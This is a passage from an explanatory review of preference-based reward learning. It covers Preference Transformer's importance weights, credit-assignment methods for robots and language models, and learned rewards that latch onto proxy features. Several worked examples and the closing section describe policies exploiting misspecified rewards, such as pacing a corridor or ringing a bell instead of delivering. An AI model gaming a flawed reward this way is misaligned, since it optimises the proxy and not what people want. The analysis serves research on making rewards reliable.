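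The rule has exceptions. In the experiments in *Mental effort and discomfort*, people's average discomfort during a tiring mental task helped predict their later ratings, as did the peak and the end. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study in which people from three countries rated whole days. The time-weighted average of their feelings predicted those ratings best, and the end of the day had little influence. The rule seems to work best for intense experiences, and watching a simulated robot presumably isn't one.

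All these experiments concern how people remember their own feelings, whereas someone who compares two recordings of a robot judges its behaviour against a goal, moments after seeing it and often with written criteria. Kim and colleagues' segments are also all 100 steps long. When lengths are equal, the sum and the average always rank segments in the same order, so the preference for the longer cold-water trial doesn't bear directly on their data. The finding about peaks and ends may still carry over.

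Kim and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study to support the claim that video game players take longer and move their eyes more in important states. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Atari-HEAD*, recorded the gaze of four amateur players over 117 hours of 20 Atari games. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, so the researchers could time each decision. But Zhang and colleagues offer the claim about important states only as a hypothesis, with a single example from Frostbite. The player took 217 milliseconds and one fixation to decide in a simple position, but 1,158 milliseconds and a series of eye movements in a complicated one.

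Zhang and colleagues did find that gaze helps to explain what players do. A program that imitated the players scored on average 115% higher when it also used predictions of where a person would look. This is evidence about which parts of the screen matter to someone choosing an action, but not about which moments of a recording matter to a judge. A player may need to think for a long time about a position that doesn't matter much to someone who watches it later.

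So some moments plausibly count for more than others, but these studies give little idea of which ones, or how much more, in a three-second clip of a robot. Kim and colleagues have their model learn this from the preference labels.

### A reward and a weight for every step

Their model, Preference Transformer, also drops the assumption that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action. That assumption causes trouble when the state omits part of the past. For example, the position and speed of a robot in mid-air don't show whether it is on its first somersault or its second.

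A transformer is the type of neural network behind chatbots. Each position in a sequence draws on information from other positions, in proportions that the network computes. For a segment of $H$ steps, Preference Transformer works as follows:

1. A causal transformer processes the states and actions. "Causal" means that each step can draw on earlier steps but not on later ones. The output is one vector per step, which summarises the segment up to that step.
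2. From each vector, the network computes a single number $\hat r_t$ and two further vectors, a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$. The number is the step's reward, and it depends on everything that has happened so far in the segment.
3. The product $q_i\cdot k_t$ measures how strongly step $i$ draws on step $t$. The network turns these products into proportions that sum to 1 over the whole segment, then averages the proportions over all $i$:

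$$w_t=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_t}}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H}e^{q_i\cdot k_{t'}}}.$$

4. The result $w_t$ is the importance weight of step $t$. The segment's score is the weighted sum $S=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$, and the difference between two scores enters the usual logistic formula.

The weights add up to a fixed total, so a step's weight depends on later steps as well as earlier ones. For example, a stumble can get less weight if a fall follows it. The training data and the loss are the same as in the standard method, so the program gets no labels showing which moments mattered.

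Kim and colleagues describe the standard model as the special case in which every weight is 1. In the network they built, the weights sum to 1, so equal weights are $1/H$ each and the score is an average rather than a sum. This makes no difference when segments have equal length, since the network can learn rewards that are $H$ times larger. It matters when lengths differ, because a constant added to every reward raises every weighted average by that constant and cancels from the difference between two scores. Comparisons between segments of different lengths would therefore not determine the constant, though they can under partial return.

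### What the weights do to the gradient

The push from a label, which is equal for every step in the standard model, is now proportional to the step's weight:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r_t}=-(1-P)\,w_t.$$

In the earlier parcel delivery example, a person prefers the delivery to a lift ride. To keep the arithmetic short, we fix the lift ride's score at 0 and the weights at the values below, and start all three rewards at 0. The model then gives the person's choice a probability of 0.5.

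| Step | Weight | First push on the reward | Reward when the scores differ by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the parcel down the corridor | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Hands the parcel over | 0.8 | 0.40 | 2.42 |
| Turns away from the door | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The rewards are proportional to the weights, so the handover gets most of the credit. A robot that paces the corridor for thirty steps still earns more than one that makes a single delivery, 9.1 points against 3.0, but its advantage has shrunk from tenfold to threefold. If the weight of 0.8 is on the corridor instead, the model can fit the label just as well, but pacing earns 24 times as much as a delivery.

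Much therefore depends on the weights, which the program has to learn from the same labels. Suppose for simplicity that $w_t$ is proportional to $e^{u_t}$, where training adjusts the number $u_t$. For the preferred segment,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_t}=-(1-P)\,w_t\,(\hat r_t-S).$$

Training raises $u_t$ if the step's reward is above the segment's score and lowers it if the reward is below. If all rewards and weights start equal, the last bracket is zero and the label doesn't separate the steps, just as in the standard model. If the handover starts slightly ahead, its reward gets a larger push, which increases its weight and makes the next push larger still. The same happens to the corridor if it starts slightly ahead. The weights amplify whatever differences exist, so the right differences have to come from other comparisons, such as one with a robot that reaches the door and keeps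 the parcel.

### The policy gets the rewards without the weights

Kim and colleagues discard the weights when they train a policy. At each step, the network processes the most recent 100 steps, and the policy's reward is $\hat r_t$ for the latest step.

This matters because different combinations of rewards and weights can fit the same label. Suppose the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 as before, but all three rewards equal 2. The segment's score is still 2, so the model fits the label equally well, and a plot of the weights would show a spike at the handover. But the policy gets 2 points for every step in the corridor, and pacing is ten times as good as delivering again. Putting the most weight on the right moment improves the policy only if it also leads the model to learn the right rewards.

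Whether to discard the weights depends on what they represent. People may overreact to a striking moment, and if the weight absorbs the overreaction, the reward without it is closer to what they want. Discarding the weights would then be sensible for the cold-water choices, where people accepted extra pain because the experience ended more mildly. But if the weight represents how much a moment matters to the goal, the policy loses that information. Kim and colleagues don't choose between these readings. They mention using the weights in policy training, or to select more informative comparisons, as future work.

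A reward that depends on the past is also mismatched with a policy that responds only to the present state. Kim and colleagues tried giving the policy some history too, by feeding it the previous step's predicted reward. This made the results worse, and the average for maze navigation fell from 49.4 to 37.8. They suspect that the training algorithm's settings suited only policies without history.

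### Scores with human labels

The main experiments used twelve datasets of recorded behaviour from simulated robots. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. In the locomotion tasks, a one-legged or two-legged robot has to move forward without falling, and in the manipulation tasks, a robot arm lifts a cube or puts a can in a bin. The policies learned from the recordings alone.

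The researchers labelled 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset themselves. Most datasets took them ten minutes or less, and the longest took one to two hours. They followed written criteria. For AntMaze, the priority was to reach the goal quickly without wandering or falling, and a fallen robot ranked lower even if it was closer to the goal.

The table gives average scores. For AntMaze and locomotion, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For manipulation, the scores are success rates in per cent. The earlier history-based model uses an LSTM, an older type of network, and adds up its rewards with equal weights.

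| Tasks | Standard model | Earlier history-based model | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Manipulation | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Preference Transformer has the best average among the learned rewards on all three kinds of task, and on locomotion it nearly equals the task reward. But 18 points of its 21-point lead over the standard model on locomotion come from a single dataset for the one-legged robot, where it scored 84.5 and the standard model scored 11.6. On the two-legged robot, all three learned rewards were within six points of each other.

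The table doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the earlier history-based model also differs from Preference Transformer in its network. A second set of experiments helps a little. Kim and colleagues replaced their own labels with labels from a program that added up the task reward over each segment. The program weighs every step equally, so modelling how people weigh moments should give no advantage. On AntMaze, Preference Transformer still scored 50.0, against 26.3 for the standard model and 39.0 for the history-based one. Kim and colleagues suggest that using history lets it produce a better-shaped reward. If so, most of its lead on AntMaze probably has little to do with how people weigh moments. On locomotion, however, it scored only slightly higher than the standard model with these labels, at 80.1 against 79.6, so its lead there almost disappeared.

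The AntMaze scores are also affected by a serious bug in the environment, which led An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) to leave AntMaze out of their tests in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, explain that the bug affects how the environment randomises goals, and that after An and colleagues fixed it, leading algorithms scored below 12 even with the true reward. All the reward models in the table faced the same bug, so their order might stay the same after a fix, but with scores that low there would be little to compare.

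Kim and colleagues also judged the trained AntMaze agents by eye. They compared pairs of runs without knowing which reward each agent had been trained on, and skipped pairs in which both agents failed. Over 40 trials, they preferred the Preference Transformer agents to agents trained on either of the other learned rewards. Since the judges had also written the criteria and labelled the training data, this is a fair test of whether the agents do what these judges wanted, but weaker evidence that they do what other people would want.

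The best demonstration of the value of history is a double backflip. The one-legged robot learned to turn over twice in each jump from 300 comparisons, which the researchers gave in three rounds of 100. An agent with a standard reward model failed to learn this, as expected if the reward cannot count rotations. Christiano and colleagues had used three times as many comparisons for a single backflip, although training methods had also improved since then.

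### The curves behind "critical events"

Kim and colleagues conclude that their model can learn a well-specified reward and "capture critical events within a trajectory". The published evidence for the second claim is curves for two segments from one AntMaze dataset and some videos in which a coloured border shows each frame's weight.

In the first segment, the robot succeeds. Its reward rises as it approaches the goal, and the weight spikes when the robot turns right towards it. In the second, the robot struggles to get out of a corner and flips over. Its reward is low and drops when it flips, which is also when the weight spikes. The weight follows a different curve from the reward.

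These curves are sensible, but the researchers picked out the critical events by looking at the segments. They don't report how often spikes coincide with such events in a larger sample, or compare the spikes with moments that a judge had marked beforehand. The spike at the flip is also less surprising than the other one, because the judges had written criteria for marking down a robot that had fallen over. We also can't tell from the plots alone whether a spike shows that people cared about an event.

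The curves show only that the reward rises and falls in the right places in two segments, which is limited evidence that it is well specified. The policy scores are broader evidence, but they test the reward indirectly.

### Re-tests and extensions

Rajaram and colleagues retrained Preference Transformer on Kim and colleagues' human labels for the four locomotion datasets. Its policies scored between 74 and 110, averaging 87, slightly above the original result. Compared step by step, the learned rewards and the task rewards had correlations of 0.04 and −0.09 for the one-legged robot, and 0.34 and 0.50 for the two-legged one. Yet the labelling criteria closely resembled the task reward, which also favours speed and stability. An and colleagues had already plotted the model's rewards against the true ones for the one-legged robot and found a poor match.

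A low correlation doesn't prove that a reward is wrong, because potential-based shaping can reduce the correlation to almost nothing without changing the best policies. But Preference Transformer clearly doesn't recover the task reward step by step, even where its policies do well. When Rajaram and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels for one of the two-legged datasets, the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.11, but the policy's score stayed at about 109.

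An and colleagues accept that people may focus on part of a segment and ignore the rest, but they argue that if nobody knows how to divide a judgement among the steps, it is safer not to try. Their method trains a network to predict which of two segments people prefer, then trains the policy to act more like the preferred segments, without learning a reward. In Rajaram and colleagues' tests with the original labels, this method scored 108 on one of the one-legged datasets, where Preference Transformer scored 90, but 47 on one of the two-legged datasets, where Preference Transformer scored 74.

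Later work has kept history-dependent rewards more consistently than importance weights. *PrefMoE* builds on PrefMMT, a 2025 transformer that processes states and actions separately before combining them. It adds several "experts", which are parallel copies of the final stage that can learn to reward different things. A router blends the experts' rewards in proportions that vary by segment. The model scores a segment by summing its history-dependent rewards, without importance weights. Kim and colleagues had called for tests with people other than themselves, and *PrefMoE*'s labels for AntMaze and locomotion came from 100 crowd workers.

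| Tasks | Standard model | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, two datasets | 25.6 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Locomotion, six datasets | 60.7 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Meta-World manipulation, five tasks | 62.7 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

The datasets and labels differ from Kim and colleagues', so the numbers aren't directly comparable with theirs. But PrefMMT beat the standard model by 23 points on AntMaze, close to Preference Transformer's 29-point lead. A transformer that uses history can apparently get most of this improvement without weighting the moments, though the AntMaze bug may affect these scores too. The standard model did best on one manipulation task, closing a window, perhaps because the movement always follows the same sequence.

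The experts are meant to help when people disagree about what counts. With labels from only 10 people, PrefMoE and PrefMMT performed about equally well on locomotion, and PrefMoE's advantage grew with the number of people. This fits the idea that different judges base their judgements on different moments. However, the router's input is the segment, not the judge's identity. If one person judges a pair by speed and another judges the same pair by balance, the model still has to assign the same probability to both people's choices.

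*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports the least favourable re-test of Preference Transformer, in a comparison of several methods on eight Meta-World tasks. With 100 labels per task, Preference Transformer succeeded in 34% of attempts on average and the standard model in 45%. With 200 labels, the averages were 39% and 42%. Preference Transformer did better at pushing an object into a hole but never succeeded at a similar sweeping task, where the standard model succeeded in 40% of attempts with 100 labels and 23% with 200. The researchers suspect that the larger model is too complex for some of the tasks, which seems likely with so few labels.

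They also plotted the learned rewards for a task in which a robot arm closes a box. The standard model's rewards were almost flat within each segment. Preference Transformer's rewards varied much more, but still differed substantially from the true reward. The researchers attribute this to labels that cover only whole segments. Their method instead takes the weights from a recording of an expert doing the task.

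## The view that the weights must come from outside the labels

Preference Transformer must infer which steps were decisive from labels that apply only to whole segments. Several groups conclude that one label per pair doesn't contain this information, so it must come from another source.

This view is too strong, because labels can in principle supply the weights. The comparison with a robot that stands at the door and keeps the parcel isolates the handover. But randomly chosen segments rarely differ in only one step, and labels take people's time. With 100 labels already collected, a good guess about which steps matter may help more than another 100 labels. The judges could supply this guess by marking the decisive moments or giving their reasons. The methods below get it from other sources, and each uses a different idea of what counts as important.

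### Steps that help to predict the future

Verma and Metcalf's method, Hindsight PRIOR, takes its weights from a transformer trained to predict the next state from all the states and actions so far. At the end of a segment, the method records how strongly the transformer drew on each step $t$ for its last prediction, averaged over the network's layers. This gives each step a share $\alpha_t$. Verma and Metcalf reason that people attend only to the parts of a behaviour they need to judge it, and that the steps most useful for prediction summarise the behaviour well.

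The shares then guide the reward model. The rewards that it currently gives to the steps of a segment add up to a predicted return $\hat G$. The method divides this total again in proportion to the shares, and penalises the reward model for departing from the result:

$$L=L_{\text{preference}}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\bigl(\hat r_t-\alpha_t\hat G\bigr)^2.$$

In the parcel example, suppose the shares are 0.1 for the corridor, 0.8 for the handover and 0.1 for the turn, and the predicted return is 2. The targets are then 0.2, 1.6 and 0.2. A reward of 2/3 for every step fits the label equally well but has a penalty of 0.44 before multiplication by $\lambda$. Here the importance of a step goes into the reward the policy receives, whereas Preference Transformer discards its weights before policy training.

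The tests used nine simulated robot tasks and compared the method with PEBBLE, a 2021 method by Kimin Lee and colleagues that Hindsight PRIOR builds on. The score is the policy's success rate or return as a fraction of what a policy trained on the true reward achieves, averaged over all of training, so faster learning raises it. Hindsight PRIOR scored 0.66 to PEBBLE's 0.56 on six manipulation tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, and 0.59 to PEBBLE's 0.48 on three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC). Two tasks, opening a window and sweeping an object into a hole, account for 60% of the total gain on MetaWorld, and there was no gain on making a four-legged robot walk (0.65 to PEBBLE's 0.66).

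A program produced all the labels by choosing the segment with the higher total true reward. The program has no selective attention, so the gains can't come from matching the way people watch a robot. The gains suggest instead that the steps useful for prediction tend to be the ones where a hand-written task reward is large. That would be useful to know about these tasks, but it is different from the psychological claim that motivated the method.

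Verma and Metcalf tested whether any redistribution would work as well. When they gave every step an equal share, the results were about the same as PEBBLE's or slightly better, but clearly worse than with the predictor's shares, so those shares do contain useful information. In another variant, they rescaled the shares so that the largest in each segment was always $e$ (about 2.7) times the smallest. This did about as well as the original, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on giving a few critical events much larger shares than the rest. Moderately larger shares for the right steps may be enough.

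The method failed completely when $\lambda$ was so large that the preference loss had little effect, because the added term does not depend on which segment the person preferred. That term is zero whenever the rewards are proportional to the shares, whatever their total, even if every reward is 0. The shares can determine how to divide credit, but the labels must determine its total amount and sign.

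In research on language models, *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) separates attribution, which identifies "what contributed to obtaining this trajectory", from credit assignment, which identifies "what contributed to getting this reward". The predictor's shares measure attribution. If a delivery robot brushes against a resident and carries on, the contact may have no effect on where the robot goes next, so a predictor may give it little weight, though it could easily decide a person's judgement. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that their method assumes that what is important for prediction is also important to an arbitrary person, and that people may differ in what they find important.

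### Steps that resemble an expert's

An expert demonstration is more closely tied to the task. Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), the method that *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces, needs only one. For each step of a labelled segment, it finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. The importance weight of the step is

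$$w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H}e^{-d_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour the closest steps. As in Preference Transformer, the segment's score is the weighted sum of its rewards. But SPW fixes the weights before reward learning starts, so they cannot drift along with the rewards.

The table gives success rates in per cent with 100 labels for five of the eight MetaWorld tasks on which the researchers compared SPW with other methods. LiRE, a 2024 method, learns from rankings of several segments. SEABO uses no preference labels and rewards closeness to the demonstration.

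| Task | Standard model | Preference Transformer | LiRE | SEABO | SPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 1.6 | 0.8 | 16.8 | 0.4 | 46.8 |
| Open a drawer | 92.4 | 72.4 | 80.0 | 1.6 | 99.2 |
| Pull a lever | 98.0 | 75.6 | 94.8 | 0.0 | 98.4 |
| Pull a handle | 30.0 | 21.6 | 61.2 | 12.0 | 53.2 |
| Sweep | 40.4 | 0.0 | 46.4 | 54.4 | 50.0 |

Closing the box is the most striking case, because the labels and the demonstration were each nearly useless there without the other. Imitating the demonstration directly did somewhat better, at 17.6%. Over all eight tasks, SPW averaged 62%, LiRE 54% and the standard model 45%. But LiRE was better than SPW at pulling the handle with both 100 and 200 labels, and SEABO was better at sweeping with 100 labels. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, where standard deviations of 10 to 15 points are common.

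LiRE and the standard model had no demonstration, so some of SPW's lead may come from the extra information. A fairer comparison is with methods that use both labels and a demonstration. The best of these, D-REX, averaged 47% with 100 labels.

How the weights are used in training also matters. The researchers put their weights into Verma and Metcalf's redistribution loss and tried it on three tasks. With 100 labels, the success rates were 39% for sweeping, 31% for the handle and 34% for turning a dial, almost the same as the standard model's without weights. They suspect that the extra loss conflicts with the preference loss.

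In a smaller test, experienced annotators gave 200 labels for each of two tasks. SPW closed a box in 56% of attempts and Preference Transformer in 19%. For sweeping an object into a hole, the rates were 70% and 39%. The researchers think SPW did better because people judge by a few key states, which SPW can identify. The test doesn't show this directly, since nobody recorded which states the annotators judged by.

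A step's likeness to an expert's demonstration may also not show how important the step is. An expert who delivers a parcel has to carry it down the corridor first, so both the corridor and the handover match the demonstration, and only the turn away from the door might not. With distances of 0, 0 and 2 and $\tau=0.7$, the best setting in the researchers' tests, the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.03. Suppose the program starts from zero rewards and learns from the one label that prefers the delivery to the lift ride, with the lift ride's score fixed at 0. Pacing the corridor for thirty steps then earns nearly fifteen times as much as a delivery, compared with ten times as much under equal weights. Using the demonstration to set the weights therefore makes the error worse, though other labels may correct it.

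SPW can direct credit towards steps that look like success, but it gives little weight to the steps that caused a failure. A fall looks nothing like an expert's behaviour, so SPW gives it a low weight even if it is the whole reason a person rejected the segment. In Kim and colleagues' AntMaze example, by contrast, Preference Transformer put its highest weight on such a moment.

### Flat rewards and the claim that the loss stops pushing

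In segments from the box and dial tasks, SPW's rewards rose and fell with the true reward, while the standard model's stayed nearly flat. The researchers also compared histograms of the rewards for a task in which the robot pulls out a peg. More than 40% of the true rewards were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. SPW's histogram had a similar shape but contained more high rewards, while the standard model's rewards clustered around 0.4 to 0.5. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and learned rewards, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical, was 0.48 for SPW and 4.46 for the standard model.

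The curves are better evidence than the histograms. A histogram shows how often each reward value occurs but not when, so randomly shuffling all of SPW's rewards among the steps would leave the divergence at 0.48. The curves show the timing, but only for a few segments.

The paper explains the flat curves by a property of the loss. Once the preferred segment has the higher total, it argues, the cross-entropy loss "stops pushing the two trajectories apart", and most states end up with similar, average rewards. This is incorrect. The push has strength $1-P$, which shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero:

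| Lead of the preferred segment | Strength of the push |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 |

Training does not stop when the lead turns positive. With a single label, the lead keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the training time. For training to stop there, the loss would have to be flat for every positive lead $d$, as $\max(0,-d)$ is.

The equal push on every step explains the flat curves more simply. Small differences also add up over many steps. An average difference of 0.08 per step gives a lead of 4 over 50 steps, so near-flat rewards can fit the labels well. The remedy may still be right, since unequal weights break the symmetry between steps, but it addresses how the push is divided rather than when it ends.

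*PAWS* (2026) traces the credit problem to another cause, a mismatch between how programs train a reward and how they use it. A standard program fits the reward to whole segments, but the policy then relies on the reward's value at single steps. *PAWS* proposes using segments at both stages. If this diagnosis is right, a program doesn't necessarily need to know which step mattered, as long as it never uses the reward model to score a single step in isolation.

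### Edited behaviour from a language model

If the most informative comparison is between two segments that differ in one step, a program could try to make such pairs. PRIMT does this with the help of GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. As Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, describe it, the method works as follows whenever one trajectory is clearly preferred to another:

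1. The language model lists the steps that it takes to have caused the preference.
2. It chooses one of them and makes a small change that should make the behaviour worse. In one example, the robot hesitates briefly before it grasps a cube. The rest stays the same, apart from some smoothing of the neighbouring steps.
3. The language model compares the original with the edited version. The program keeps the pair only if the original wins.

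This produces the kind of contrast in which the robot reaches the door and keeps the parcel. An additional loss then tells the reward model where the difference lies. If $E$ is the set of edited steps, $r_t$ the reward for a step of the original and $r'_t$ the reward for the same step of the edited version, the loss is

$$\sum_{t\in E}\log\bigl(1+e^{\,r'_t-r_t}\bigr)+\sum_{t\notin E}(r_t-r'_t)^2.$$

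The first sum is the usual preference loss, applied to single steps. The second keeps the rewards equal at every other step. A reward model without memory already gives the same reward to a step that is identical in both versions, so the second sum affects only steps that the smoothing has changed.

Wang and colleagues used $R^2$ to measure how well the learned rewards matched the true ones. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is as accurate as always guessing the average true reward, and a negative value is worse than that guess.

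| Task | PRIMT | Without the additional loss | Without edited trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Pick up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Stack cubes | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 |
| Open a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 |
| Insert a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

On two tasks, picking up an object and opening a door, the edited trajectories did more harm than good when the program treated them as ordinary comparisons. Most of the benefit on these tasks came from identifying the changed step for the reward model. This supports the general argument that a label for a whole segment leaves out useful information.

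But no human judged anything in these experiments. Foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4o) supplied the preference labels, the causes and the edits. In the third step, the same language model checks whether its own edit worked, so a consistent misconception about the task would pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on what these models can do. The match with the true reward is reassuring, but the tasks have short, conventional goals, such as "to open a door with a revolving joint", on which a language model and a person would probably agree. The results are weaker evidence that the method works where people's wishes are unusual or hard to put into a sentence.

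### Spreading one score over a reply

The credit problem is larger for chatbots. A reward model gives a single score to a complete reply, which may contain hundreds of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) noticed that the reward model already contains something like importance weights, because it is a transformer and draws on the reply's tokens in different proportions to produce its score. Their method takes these proportions $\alpha_t$ from the last layer and gives each token the reward $\alpha_t R$, where $R$ is the score of the whole reply. A more general version distributes only part of the score this way and gives the rest at the end of the reply.

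They argue that this is potential-based shaping and therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The argument has a gap, because a potential must depend only on the current state, but an early token's share of the score depends on the rest of the reply, which the model hasn't written yet. A simpler argument partly supports their conclusion. The shares add up to 1, so every reply keeps its total reward, and the ranking of policies by total reward stays the same.

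However, the usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), credits a token only with the rewards that arrive from that token onwards, not with the reply's total. Suppose a reply needs one last token and there are two choices. The first makes the reply worth 1 and gives the last token a 0.1 share, so the token receives 0.1. The second makes the reply worth 0.5 and gives the last token a 0.9 share, so it receives 0.45, and PPO favours the worse reply. If half of the score stays at the end and only the other half is divided by share, the last token receives 0.55 for the better reply and 0.475 for the worse one, so PPO favours the better reply.

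In practice the method trained well. The table shows the average score from the reward model during training.

| Task | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, equal shares achieve most of the gain, so the main benefit there seems to be that rewards arrive throughout the reply. Attention matters more for film reviews. An automated judge preferred the dialogue model trained with attention shares to the one trained in the usual way in 69% of comparisons.

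However, these shares come from a reward model trained on the labels, not from outside them. They show what that model uses, whether or not people care about it. Chan and colleagues warn that easier optimisation could make a flawed reward model easier to exploit, although they saw no sign of this in their experiments. They also note that all the tokens in a reply get rewards of the same sign, so a good sentence and a bad one that get equal attention also get equal credit.

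Later methods measure each token's contribution more directly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes RED, which trains a small linear model to estimate each token's contribution from the reward model's internal states. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) criticises attention shares for being a heuristic rather than "a uniquely justified allocation rule". The Shapley value from game theory has the best claim to being such a rule, and *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) uses it in a method called SCAR. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the score when the token joins the others, taken over every order in which they could join. It can be negative, and the values add up to the total score. They divide the reward model's score fairly among the tokens, but they include any mistakes in that score.

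Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start with a reward model that scores each step of a mathematical argument. They use the gradient of the score to estimate, for all tokens at once, how much the score would change if a meaningless filler token replaced each one. Tokens with a large effect get a larger reward in a good step and a larger penalty in a bad one, whether they raised or lowered the score. A token that made a good step slightly worse therefore earns a bonus. A version that took account of the direction of the effect did worse. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because positive and negative effects don't balance within a step.

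A 7-billion-parameter model trained with their method scored 40.3% on a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 28.8% when trained only on the correctness of final answers. The method both adds step scores and divides them among tokens, so this comparison doesn't show how much the division contributes.

Other researchers look for the weights in the language model that writes the answer. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) give more credit to tokens that later parts of the answer draw on heavily. To test whether these tokens matter, they took 70 mathematics problems, replaced either one of these tokens or one that later text drew on little, and let the model continue. Replacing the heavily used token changed the later reasoning more in 87% of trials. This is good evidence that such tokens influence what follows, which is attribution in Ielanskyi and colleagues'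 sense, but a token can change the reasoning without improving it.

Ielanskyi and colleagues instead credit each stretch of reasoning according to how much it raises the probability of the known correct answer and of a reference solution. This does measure credit for the reward, but it requires someone to know the answer in advance, and with human preferences there is no such answer.

In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviews its own attempt and identifies the turn where it first went wrong. It then restarts from that turn, and only what follows receives credit. As in PRIMT, a language model judges what was important, but here the environment runs and scores the new attempt, so a wrong diagnosis can show up as a failed retry. The equivalent for human preferences would be to show a person the original and the retry and ask which is better. The comparison would then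 be chosen using a language model's guess, but the person would still decide whether the change mattered.

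## The view that learned rewards settle on proxies: evidence from control tasks

Identifying the step that decided a judgement doesn't establish what the person liked about it. Suppose the doorbell rings at every delivery in the training segments. A program that attributes the judgement entirely to the handover may still learn to reward the bell. The bell is then a proxy feature, one that accompanies what people want in the training data but isn't what they want. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, argue that learned rewards easily come to depend on such features, even when they are trained on many labels and predict preferences accurately.

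### How a proxy gets into the reward

Tien and colleagues explain the problem with a causal diagram. Some features of the state, $x$, determine the true reward. Other features, $z$, have no effect on the reward but are correlated with $x$, either because $x$ and $z$ share a cause or because of how someone collected the data. The labels depend on the true reward and on human error. The program receives $x$, $z$ and the labels, but not the causal arrows between them.

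The parcel problem returns here with features in place of steps. Let $x$ be the number of deliveries in a segment, $z$ the number of rings, and $ax+bz$ the learned reward. Write $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$ for the differences between the preferred segment and the other one. The push on each weight is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=-(1-P)\,\Delta x,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=-(1-P)\,\Delta z.$$

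If each delivery comes with exactly one ring, $\Delta x=\Delta z$ in every pair, so training that starts from zero raises the delivery weight $a$ and the ring weight $b$ together. Once both reach 1, a delivery earns 2, and the model predicts with probability 0.88 that a person prefers a delivery to a lift ride. The model does equally well on held-out pairs from the same source. But a robot that keeps the parcel and rings ten times earns 10, more than it would for making the delivery.

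Policy training searches for the behaviour with the highest learned reward, so it moves the robot towards states where the bell no longer indicates a delivery. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, in which the learned reward predicts held-out preferences well but produces poor behaviour when a policy optimises it. A second version of their diagram covers features that matter to people but are missing from the program's input, so the program can only use substitutes.

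Eric Michaud, Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell had already illustrated this danger with a car's brake indicator in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). The light is correlated with the reward but doesn't cause the driver to brake, and a policy that learned to value it would probably be unsafe.

### Three tasks with a known true reward

Tien and colleagues tested this in simulations where the true reward was predefined. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. An expert policy carried out each task with a varying share of random actions, from none to all. This produced 324 runs, and a program compared every pair by true reward, which gave 52,326 error-free preferences. The reward network's input included everything needed to compute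 the true reward, along with some irrelevant features.

The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

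A policy can also perform poorly because training failed to find behaviour that earns a high reward. Tien and colleagues ruled this out by scoring both policies with both rewards.

| Task | Learned reward's score for its own policy | Learned reward's score for the good policy | True score of the learned reward's policy | True score of the good policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
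| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |

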